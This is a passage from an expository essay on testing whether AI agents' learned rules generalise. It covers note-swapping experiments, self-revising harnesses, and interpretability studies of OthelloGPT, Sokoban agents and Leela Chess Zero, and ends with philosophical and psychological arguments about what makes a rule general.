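Saved programs were very useful when a familiar rule returned and made no measurable difference otherwise, as one would expect of programs that each solve one kind of puzzle. More general notes were possible in principle, because the code that generates the familiar puzzles uses a shared library of 160 basic operations. Lenton and colleagues suggest that an agent could have noted these operations and reused them. None of the harness-based agents measurably did so, but for GLM-5.3 Flash the interval includes a saving of up to 16%, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

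In the "expert guidance" shown in the table, the researchers told the agent to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the examples, save it and reuse it. GLM-5.3 Flash worked out the rules in its library, but the savings on puzzles with familiar rules depended heavily on the researchers' method for keeping those rules.

A note may also seem unhelpful because the model never saw it. Without the guidance, GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule in words for every task. But its harness showed it only six saved entries per puzzle, selected without information about which puzzle was coming, so the model saw the relevant rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. A tester who looked only at the score might have concluded that the rules were bad.

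Training the weights was the only method that helped with unfamiliar rules. Qwen3.5-9B learned to imitate the replies that GLM-5.3 Flash would have given in the situations Qwen got into. Some of the benefit came from learning to use the harness, because untrained Qwen solved only 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles in the harness, compared with 31 in a plain question-and-answer loop. After training it solved between 47 and 52, so it had learned more than how to operate the tools. The guidance also had an indirect role here, because GLM received it even though Qwen didn't. Part of Qwen's apparent skill may therefore be the researchers' procedure, learned from GLM's examples.

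*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests smaller changes between situations. Its 20 text games have hidden rules that defy common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents play each game several times and can carry experience from one attempt to the next. For some games, Li and colleagues compared attempts at an identical game with attempts in which the characters, objects or layout changed but the rule didn't.

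The learning slope is the average number of points an agent gains per attempt on a normalised scale. Claude Sonnet 5's slope fell from 4.90 to 2.23 when the details changed, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. Qwen 3.8 Max's slope rose from 3.16 to 3.57. Each figure is based on three trials per game, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Some of the larger differences can be explained by behavior in the logs. In a game about pleasing one's boss, Opus 5 applied a rule learned from earlier bosses to new ones, whereas Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences. Some agents kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed. While the menu stayed the same, "choose the third dish" and "choose the dish with the property the king likes" had led to the same choice, much as "go right" and "reach the coin" led to the same behavior in CoinRun. These are all examples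 of transfer within a game, so they don't show whether what an agent learned from bosses would help it with kings.

Notes can also be too general. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one method had the agent revise its own instructions after each attempt. After one combination failed, the agent wrote a rule against many others it had never tried, including one that would have worked. Kimi K3 learned faster with the complete record of play than with any method that condensed experience into lessons, but Opus 5 did best with methods based on revision or reflection. A full record at least lets the agent check how much evidence a rule had.

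More experience doesn't reliably help either. Rodionov had agents attempt seven tutorial labyrinths with the map in view, then a final one with the map hidden. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's score at both effort settings, in one case from 50.9 to 46.7. They helped GPT-5.6 Sol at one setting and had mixed effects at the other.

### Harnesses that rewrite themselves

Some systems let a language model revise the whole harness, including its prompts, tools and memory. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies usually scored a harness on the same tasks used to improve it. For their own test, they split Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for revising the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. The average final test score across three models was 63.2% with both the original and the revised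 harness.

They also asked whether the gains on familiar tasks came from a better harness or from more attempts. When the agent could check its answers with the tasks' own tests, five independent attempts with the original harness solved 82% of the tasks at least once, while five attempts with successive revised harnesses solved 79%. Revising the harness therefore did no better than retrying with the original one.

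On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, revising the harness separately for each game was much more successful. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5%, compared with 43.3% with a fixed harness and the same number of actions, and GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 38.2%, compared with 21.1%. This is evidence that the agents could adapt to a game while playing it, but not that what they learned transfers, because each revised harness was used only in the game it was revised for. Scores on BP35 stayed below 9% in every set-up with either model, which fits the suspicion that the game is hard.

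Some of the tools the agents wrote look like they could be useful in other games. The name of one, "frame_diff", suggests that it compares successive screens, which would help in many games. Wang and colleagues didn't try the tools from one game in another, so it isn't known how widely the tools apply.

### Running the agent with another game's notes

A tester can measure how widely saved notes apply by swapping them. The same frozen model, in the same harness, plays new levels of a game with notes from earlier levels of that game, with notes from another game, and with no notes. A fourth run uses notes of similar length on an unrelated subject, such as cooking, to check whether extra text in itself helps or distracts. The scores below are invented.

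| Notes given to the agent | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Unrelated subject, similar length | 38 |
| Another game in the claimed domain | 50 |
| Earlier levels of the same game | 70 |

Notes on another game raise the score from 38 to 50, and this 12-point gain is the best estimate of how much the agent gains from notes that hold across the two games. Notes on this game raise the score to 70, and the further 20 points come from what is specific to it. If the score with another game's notes had stayed at 38, the agent's notes would have been useful but domain-specific.

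The agent must not add to its notes during these runs, because an agent that starts without notes would soon have some. It should start afresh before each level, as the control in *Continual-ARC* does. The levels must be new, since otherwise a saved list of moves would look like a rule. An agent needs practice attempts to write its notes, so a comparison of two ways of learning must give the agent without notes the same number of attempts. The tester should record which notes reached the model.

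Testing the notes on one pair of games isn't enough. A rulebook from a game where red tiles are deadly could ruin the agent's play in a game where red tiles are the goal, even if it also contains excellent general advice. The two effects may cancel, leaving a score no better than with no notes. It helps to exchange notes among several games in both directions, and to remove every line that mentions a particular object or level and test the remaining lines alone.

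The tester can apply the same method to the developers' part of the harness by removing one prompt, tool or script at a time and testing on games that the developers haven't seen. A result may depend on the combination of model and harness. In Li and colleagues' games, GPT-5.6 Sol's average best score was 57.0 in the independent harness OpenCode and 74.3 in OpenAI's Codex. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 72.0 in OpenCode, so which model scores higher depends on Sol's harness. Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to models having trained in their makers' own harnesses. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes varying the names and formats of tools during training so that the model doesn't depend on one set.

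Another test is to give the notes to a different model. When Qwen3.5-9B received the notes and programs that GLM-5.3 Flash had written, and both models had the expert guidance, it saved 0.34 on familiar rules but nothing measurable on unfamiliar ones. So at least part of the strategy for the familiar puzzles was in the text, and a weaker model could use it. Exchanging text can't remove a strategy that training has put into the weights, such as anything Qwen3.5-9B learned from its teacher's use of the guidance.

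## Examining the agent's internal computation

To study a strategy that training has stored in an agent's weights, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes to turn an observation into an action.

Someone who knows how the network chooses its actions can eliminate some of the rules that fit its test results and predict what it will do in untested cases. Probing, intervention and extraction examine the computation more directly than the importance maps that couldn't settle the question in Pong.

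### Reading a quantity from the activations

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations while the network stays frozen. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where the h's are activations and training sets the w's and b. If the question has several possible answers, each gets its own score and the highest wins. Researchers keep probes simple so that the probe can't work out the answer by itself.

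OthelloGPT, a network with 25 million parameters, is a standard example. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs. The network learned to predict the legal next moves from only lists of moves in random legal games, with no picture of the board.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) recounts how two teams probed OthelloGPT. The first team's linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time. The second team's linear probes for whether each square held a disc of the player about to move, a disc of the opponent, or nothing were right more than 99% of the time. The network does keep track of the board, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Yuan and Søgaard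 (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout.

A probe may fail only because the researchers defined the quantity differently from how the network represents it. It can also succeed when the network doesn't represent the quantity. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle stays almost level with the ball, so a probe for the ball's height would succeed on a network that represents only that paddle. Testing the probe on games in which the opponent freezes would expose the mistake. Even if the network represents the ball, it may not use that information to choose its action.

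### Changing an activation and watching the action

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information in its activations by changing those activations. They can set an activation to zero (ablation), replace it with its value from another input (patching), or add to it (steering), then check whether the output changes as they predicted. When researchers edited OthelloGPT's activations until the probes decoded a different board, the network's predictions shifted to moves legal on the new board.

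Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes and interventions to study an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game to plan with. They first trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if any, and similar probes to predict the agent's own path. Probes that read the agent's activations did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the agent had already computed much of what was needed to predict its moves.

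The researchers then drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board while the agent was computing. The arrows formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some routes ran into an obstacle, and the agent replaced them. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the predictions became more accurate.

Finally, they built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for the first step of the long route to those for the appropriate square. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route when they intervened in the last of its three layers.

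| Intervention | Directions from trained probes | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent should walk the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent should push a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions are an important control because almost any disturbance on the short route might drive the agent off it. In the first row, the success rate of the random directions varied greatly between attempts, while the trained directions worked nearly every time.

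A probe can still pick out the wrong activations. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies another Sokoban agent of the same design and reads its plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation per square, and many of these channels represent movement in a single direction. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement produced the intended action in 53% of cases, compared with 21% when the activations were changed along directions taken from a probe. For box movements, the rates were 86% and 83%. The paper concludes that the probes had partly relied on channels that only correlate with the plan.

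Ablating a channel by setting it to zero may break a network simply because that channel is never zero in normal play. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore erased only what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute the rest from the current screen. Doing this to the 59 channels they had linked to the plan cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because doing it to a random 37 of the plan channels still cut the rate by 41.3%.

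### Extracting rules that a person can read

Extraction replaces part of a network with explicit rules. Delfosse and colleagues turned a whole Pong policy into a decision tree, but their network had been designed for extraction. For each neuron in OthelloGPT, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, which helps compute which moves are legal, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons.

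A tree can fit a neuron well and still miss what matters to the rest of the network, so they replaced the neurons with the trees. OthelloGPT's predictions stayed accurate, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the same neurons without replacing them.

They also tested individual rules. Suppose a tree describes a neuron as detecting that a certain diagonal makes a move legal. Switching off all such neurons should reduce the move's probability when that diagonal makes it legal, but not when a different line does. For squares outside the centre, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions of the first kind and 8% of the second. The trees' descriptions are therefore partly accurate, but in about two-thirds of positions of the first kind the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability, presumably because of neurons that the trees had missed.

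### Collections of narrow rules

By then, researchers suspected that OthelloGPT contained no single procedure for working out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) describes rules tied to particular squares. One amounts to "if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent". The rule is sometimes wrong, for example when B4 already belonged to the current player, and later layers then have to correct the result. Some neurons respond mostly to how many moves have been played, which helps because corners are rarely playable early in the game.

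The researchers counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Neurons in the middle and later layers detected about three-quarters of these almost perfectly, with each neuron covering a few patterns for one square. Switching off a neuron usually had a small effect, lowering the probability of its move by about 1.5% on average in layers 3 to 6. Their interim report left open the possibility that the network also has a compact algorithm they hadn't found.

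Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a similar conclusion about how language models solve arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They patched in activations from other problems to find which parts of the model mattered, then found that those parts alone reproduced 96% of the model's performance. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough. Each tended to respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and many raised the score of every answer that fit their pattern.

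Vague rules can add up to an exact answer. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 179, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third. (This combination is invented, but the rules are of the kinds that Nikankin and colleagues describe.)

They sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types. The sorting was fairly lenient, since a neuron qualified if its pattern overlapped with the expected one by 60%, and people had drawn up the list of types. The ablations are stronger evidence. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the sums that type should help with, and by less on other sums. When the model got a sum wrong, it still had plenty of relevant rules, but they gave the correct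 answer slightly less support in total.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes a more orderly account, in which language models represent each number as a point on a helix, a spiral that combines a position along a line with angles around circles. Some layers combine the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum, much as one adds hours on a clock face, and later layers extract the answer from it. The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds to one angle of the sum's helix could look like a rule for results ending in 8, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that their heuristics may draw on features of this kind. If so, the seemingly separate rules would all depend on the same earlier procedure.

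### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and asked whether the network considers future moves by itself or judges each position by its general appearance.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 chess puzzles and keeps about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version didn't. For each puzzle, it makes a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, that greatly affects Leela's choice of move but hardly affects the weaker version's. A shallow heuristic would mostly ignore such a change. The paper then copies activations from the altered position into the original one, a square at a time.

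The square where Leela's piece would land two moves later (after the opponent's reply) was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the immediate move, reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%. A probe also identified the later move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

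These figures apply only to difficult puzzles with one clear solution that Leela finds. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they didn't test whether it compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that Leela considers several lines and looks up to seven moves ahead, but that this behavior varies greatly with the position.

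Even where the look-ahead works, the network may not act on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations of each layer directly to the part of Leela that chooses the move. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the right move but the final output was wrong. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and got similar results, so the look-ahead was still running.

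Most of the solutions involved giving up a piece, and Leela usually replaced them with quiet moves. The later layers increasingly favoured safety, which is sensible in most games. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so the preference for safety sometimes helps. Leela evidently has both a fairly general procedure and a heuristic that can override it, so a tester who had found only the procedure would have predicted the wrong moves.

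The procedure is also general only within chess. Some of the attention heads that seem to help with it follow knight moves and others follow bishop or rook moves, so they would be useless in Othello.

### Teaching the model a small new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use what they call an inductive bias probe. It briefly trains the model on a small new task, then examines the model's predictions for unseen cases rather than its activations. An ordinary probe may find many structures in a network's activations, but it can't show which of them the network relies on when it extrapolates.

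For Othello, they gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on a few labelled games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. If the model thinks in terms of boards, it should give such sequences the same label, even if it saw only one of them in training. After repeating this with many random labellings, they computed two quantities:

respecting the board = chance of the same prediction for two sequences that reach the same board

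distinguishing boards = 1 − chance of the same prediction for two sequences that reach different boards

Both are necessary, because a model that always answers 1 does perfectly on the first and fails the second completely.

A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 on the first and 0.624 on the second, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned on the same small tasks, scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning Othello had therefore not made the transformer more likely to use the board state in new tasks, although it did improve the first score for the other four types of network tested. The trained models tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves, which is understandable because they had been trained only to predict legal moves. This doesn't contradict the earlier probes, because a network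 can track the board for one purpose and still not use it when learning something else.

Their best-known experiment concerns planets. A transformer learned to predict orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. Newton's law of gravitation makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict this force, then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to extract the law behind its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't even depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

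They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. That may overstate what the strange formulas show. If the force predictions are simply poor, a search for a formula will fit their errors, which will differ between samples. The experiment is strong evidence that the model hadn't found Newton's law, but much weaker evidence that it had found five other laws.

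Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own unrelated code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors wouldn't build up. Their transformers then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also let the network see only the last few positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve, and it developed internal representations of force. The original failure was therefore specific to how that transformer was trained.

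### When a collection of heuristics amounts to a rule

Part of the apparent contrast between OthelloGPT's local rules and the Sokoban agent's search lies in how people describe them. A commenter on the Othello report points out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves, once compiled and run, makes the processor perform a long series of local checks. If the checks all ran at once, as they do in a network, an observer might see only a mass of unrelated rules. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate all the rules.

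A list of patterns can exactly reproduce Othello's rule for legal moves on an 8×8 board. A move to an empty square is legal if, in at least one of eight directions, one or more of the opponent's discs are followed by one of the player's own. A row of eight squares gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 such patterns in each direction. Rows and columns together give 21 × 8 × 4 = 672, and the diagonals give another 364. The total of 1,036 matches the number in the report and includes 76 patterns for the four centre squares, which are never empty. A network with a perfect detector for every pattern would never break the rule on an 8×8 board, so no test on that board could distinguish the list from the rule.

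A larger board could help distinguish a general rule from a list of patterns for particular squares. On a 10×10 board, the same description generates 2,256 patterns, 1,220 of which would be missing from a list of the original 1,036. This test won't work on OthelloGPT, which has no outputs for the extra squares, but it will work on the Sokoban agent, whose network applies the same weights at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues found the weights that extend a route from one square to the next. Their agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level when they multiplied these weights by 1.4, which helps it hold longer routes in place. This was a single level, and the agent needed the researchers' help, but a list of rules for particular squares would not have covered most of that board.

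The equivalent test for arithmetic would use longer numbers. A rule that favours results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum in the millions, whereas the column method that children learn works at any length. A failure on long numbers would still be ambiguous, because Llama3-8B has a single token for each number up to 1,000 and would also have to read and write longer numbers in several pieces.

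Tests on the original board can also show that a collection of heuristics is incomplete or inexact. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% by move 58. An exact rule would keep it at zero throughout. They also describe an earlier result in which a version trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another, although both openings led to the same board. Legality depends only on the board and whose turn it is, so a tester can look for such contradictions without examining the network's internals.

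The simulations of Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other, so an ellipse fitted every orbit. If a simulation included that pull and placed two heavy planets close together, Newton's law would still give the right forces, but the orbits would no longer be exact ellipses. The predictions of a network that had learned only to continue ellipses would then drift away from the true orbits.

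## Why the same rule can be called general or specific

Two people can agree about everything an agent has done and still disagree about whether its rule is general. One might describe an Othello network's legal-move detectors as over a thousand heuristics, and the other as one rule of the game. Part of this disagreement is about words. The rest is about what the agent would do in games nobody has tried yet, and evidence can settle at least some of the disagreement about those games.

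### One rule with many conditions

If an agent has one strategy for chess and another for Go, its developer could describe them as two domain-specific heuristics or as a single rule: "In chess, protect the king; in Go, surround territory." The single rule looks general because it covers both games, and adding 39 more conditions would make it cover 41. Conversely, "Get the paddle to where the ball will cross its line" can be written as a list, with one instruction for Pong, another for Breakout and so on.

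A rule's form can also mislead in other ways. Margolis and Laurence discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about modus ponens, the rule of logic for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". The rule looks specific because it applies only to arguments with exactly that form, but it also looks general because P and Q can be about anything.

The chess-and-Go rule still differs from the paddle rule. It gives no instruction for a game that isn't on its list, and it needs another clause for every new game, while the paddle rule stays the same length. Chollet gives a similar example, a chatbot whose engineer wrote a separate if/else statement for each possible query. Nobody expects the chatbot to cope with a query the engineer didn't foresee.

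Success in unlisted games is better evidence that a rule is general than brevity is. A developer could give the long rule an instruction for every game by adding "in any other game, play as you would in chess", but only results in those other games would show whether that instruction works. Brevity is indirect evidence, because a short rule that works in 41 games has little room to store a separate answer for each one and is therefore more likely to work in the next.

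A rule can contain a condition and still be general. The condition in "If the aim is to lose your pieces, offer them to the opponent; otherwise protect them" refers to a feature that any new game might have, not to a game's name. The rule could therefore work in games its author had never heard of.

### Words that hide a game's rules

"Keep many moves available" is sensible advice in many board games. To follow it, a player has to count the available moves, which requires knowing that game's rules. A chess program has to know how bishops move, which is no use in Othello. One could call the advice either a general rule that relies on some game-specific knowledge or a family of game-specific rules with the same name.

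How much of the problem the advice solves depends on the agent's input. In the General Game Playing competition, agents receive every game's rules in the same logical language, so one procedure can list the legal moves in all of them. Comparing the two players' totals then takes a line or two of code. An agent that sees only the screen has to learn what counts as a move in each game, which may be most of the problem. Anyone who claims that an agent has a general rule about mobility should therefore state whether the environment supplies the list of legal moves.

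The same difficulty affects the rule "win more material than you lose". In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, to study nine variants of chess. They found that the pieces have different values in different variants. The rule may hold in most of them, but it needs a new set of piece values for each. If an agent using the standard values loses in a variant, the tester can't tell whether the rule failed or only the values were wrong. Running the agent again with that variant's values would distinguish these explanations.

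### Grue

The choice of words even affects which rule seems to have an exception in it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented colour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out the argument. Pick some future time t. Then

grue = examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But for an emerald first examined after t, the first rule predicts green and the second predicts blue.

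The obvious objection is that "grue" is an artificial word, since its definition mentions a time. Goodman's answer was to define a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define our word "green" as

green = examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen

To that speaker, "green" is the word with a time in its definition. The two languages are symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or meaning shows which words to use for predictions. Goodman's own solution was to choose the hypothesis with the better-entrenched words when two hypotheses fit the record equally well. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used it in far more past predictions. This describes how people choose, but it gives no independent reason to expect the predictions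 they choose to be correct.

Grue-like rules are easy to construct for games. Suppose an agent has trained on 20 board games. Call a move "gainful" if it wins a piece in one of those 20 games or gives one away in any other game. "Make gainful moves" is as short as "win pieces", mentions no exceptions, and fits the training record just as well. Nobody can use brevity to choose between the two rules without first choosing a vocabulary. *Memento 3* had the same problem with its walls and columns.

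A held-out game can decide between these two rules because they recommend opposite moves there. But no finite set of games can rule out every alternative, because someone can always define another word that fits all the games tested and fails in the next one.

The tester has one advantage over Goodman's gemologist, because an agent's policy has to run on a machine. To make gainful moves, the machine must detect whether the current game is one of the 20, which it doesn't need to do if it just wins pieces. If nothing in the agent's inputs identifies the game, the agent can't be following the gainful rule. The tester could also make a new game look like a training game, or search the network for activations that distinguish training games from others. These checks eliminate many odd alternatives but not all of them, because most games look different from one another and a network can easily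 detect the differences.

### No method wins everywhere

A more sweeping argument is that the No Free Lunch theorem makes every useful rule specific, since no method can outperform the others on average over all possible problems. For example, a game might have three rooms, each with a left door and a right door, one of which is safe. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible games. The agent learns which doors were safe in the first two rooms, then chooses a door in the third. "Use the same side as last time" succeeds in four games (LLL, RLL, LRR and RRR), and "switch sides" succeeds in the other four. No other rule does better on average, because whichever doors were safe in the first two rooms, two games remain possible, one with the left door safe in the third room and one with the right.

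Something similar happens with board games. Suppose every game has a twin with the same moves but with winning and losing swapped. If there are no draws, and an agent and its opponent each play the same way in both versions, then an agent who wins 70% of the time in the original wins 30% in the twin, an average of 50%. An agent could beat that average by reading the goal from the rules, but "all possible problems" also includes games whose stated goal is false.

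Chollet replies that the theorem gives every possible problem the same weight, whereas the tasks that matter to us are very unevenly distributed. The laws of physics alone make our universe a specialised environment. In the three-room game, suppose LLL and RRR each come up 40% of the time and the other six games share the remaining 20% equally. "Use the same side as last time" then succeeds 87% of the time, and "switch sides" 13%.

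That is a good reply to the claim that all methods are equally good, but it implies that "use the same side" is only useful in worlds with enough repetition. Chollet accepts this. He compares the mind to the body, which evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Everest, swim across lakes and skydive, but would be useless on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people navigate very well in two dimensions, much worse in three and effectively not at all in four.

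If every rule is specific in this sense, the word "specific" no longer distinguishes between rules. Fodor, whom Margolis and Laurence quote, makes a similar complaint about information, noting that even the fact that everything is extended in space is specific to everything, just as the fact that cows have horns is specific to cows. "Keep the paddle at the ball's height" and Monte Carlo tree search are both specific to some class of problems, but tree search has won competitions on games its programmers had never seen. For a tester, the important difference is how large and varied each class is.

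If generality means doing well on average over a realistic spread of tasks, the tester has to choose the spread. A rule that helps in chess but hurts in a dozen obscure variants has a positive average effect if the tester weights each game by how many people play it, but may have a negative one if the tester weights every game equally.

### Assumptions that everyone shares

An agent may expect a ball to go on existing when it rolls behind a wall, and it may expect keys to open doors. Both expectations are assumptions about the world, and each is false in some environments, even though the first seems like common sense and the second seems like knowledge the agent was given.

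The assumptions that Chollet's tests permit come from Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental science about what people know from birth. They include the expectations that objects persist and that they don't act on each other at a distance. Video games often break these assumptions. Characters leave one side of the screen and reappear on the other, enemies vanish for good once out of view, and switches open doors on the far side of a level.

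That all people share object permanence is one reason to call it general, but it isn't evidence about how many environments the assumption works in. Chollet openly uses people as the standard. He thinks that the range of human tasks is the only one we can meaningfully approach at present, and that a fair comparison between people and machines requires similar starting knowledge. That is a good reason not to count object permanence as special help when comparing an agent with a person.

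The number of people who hold an assumption is separate from the number of environments it suits. Few people know the formula for tree search, though it works in a great many games. Nearly everyone expects objects not to act at a distance, and that expectation is a handicap in a game full of remote switches. The two are somewhat connected, because evolution can only build in facts that stay the same for a very long time. Chollet adds that other species share most of this built-in knowledge. An assumption common to people and other primates has therefore probably worked in many natural environments, but games don't have to resemble them.

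### Testing two scopes for a human rule

Psychologists have tried to settle this kind of dispute by experiment, usually with the Wason selection task. A participant sees four cards showing A, T, 4 and 7, and knows that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with something other than 4 can break the rule. According to *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, typically only about 10% of people get this right.

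People do far better if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 20, and the cards show a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Most then correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. (*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes similar effects in language models.) The logic is the same as before, so people can't just be applying a rule of logic that works equally well for any subject. Their rule must be narrower, and psychologists disagreed about how much narrower.

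Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, argued for a rule about social contracts: if you take a benefit, you must pay its cost. People who think in these terms look for cheats, which leads them to the right cards. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed a broader rule about permission, which they restated in reply to Cosmides. Cheng and Holyoak (1989), in *On the natural selection of reasoning theories*, divide it into four parts:

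- If you take the action, you must satisfy the precondition.
- If you don't take the action, you needn't satisfy the precondition.
- If you satisfy the precondition, you may take the action.
- If you don't satisfy the precondition, you must not take the action.

The last part explains why people check the 16-year-old.

Every social contract is also a permission, because taking a benefit is one kind of action, but many permissions involve no benefit or cost. Success on the drinking problem therefore fits both theories. Cosmides pointed out that all the permission rules in Cheng and Holyoak's earlier experiments were also social contracts. Those experiments had the same weakness as a CoinRun test in which the coin never moves. Only a permission that isn't a social contract could distinguish between the theories.

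Cosmides gave students a rule that anyone assigned to a certain high school must live in a certain town. In one version of the story, the school was a good one and living in the town was a burden. In the other, the school board simply needed accurate figures to assign the right number of teachers. People with a broad permission rule should do well with both versions, while people with only a rule for social contracts should do well with the first and badly with the second. She reports that all eight of the paper's critical tests, some of which were aimed at a third family of theories, favoured the social contract explanation.

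Cheng and Holyoak objected that her comparisons changed too many things at once. In the social-contract version of a problem about who may eat cassava root, participants had to enforce an established rule on bachelors whose motives they had reason to distrust. In the other version, the people described were law-abiding, participants had to judge whether a suspected rule was true, and the problem could be read in several ways.

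Their own experiment used a rule that islanders who go out at night must tie a piece of volcanic rock around one ankle. In two versions the rock protects the wearer from evil spirits. The table shows how many people chose exactly the right cards.

| Version | Participants | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Protective rock, sold by a priest at a high price | 37 | 86% |
| Protective rock, free to anyone | 37 | 86% |
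| Abstract rule about protection during hazardous activities | 34 | 62% |
| Rock worn as a custom, with no reason given | 36 | 28% |

The free rock is the most important case. There is nobody to cheat, yet people did just as well as with the expensive rock. This is strong evidence that a rule limited to social contracts can't explain all of people's success. The 28% is weaker evidence, because that version presented the rule as an explorers' report to verify, while the versions with protective rocks presented it as a regulation. Cheng and Holyoak had criticised Cosmides for this kind of mismatch, which the comparison between free and expensive rocks avoids.

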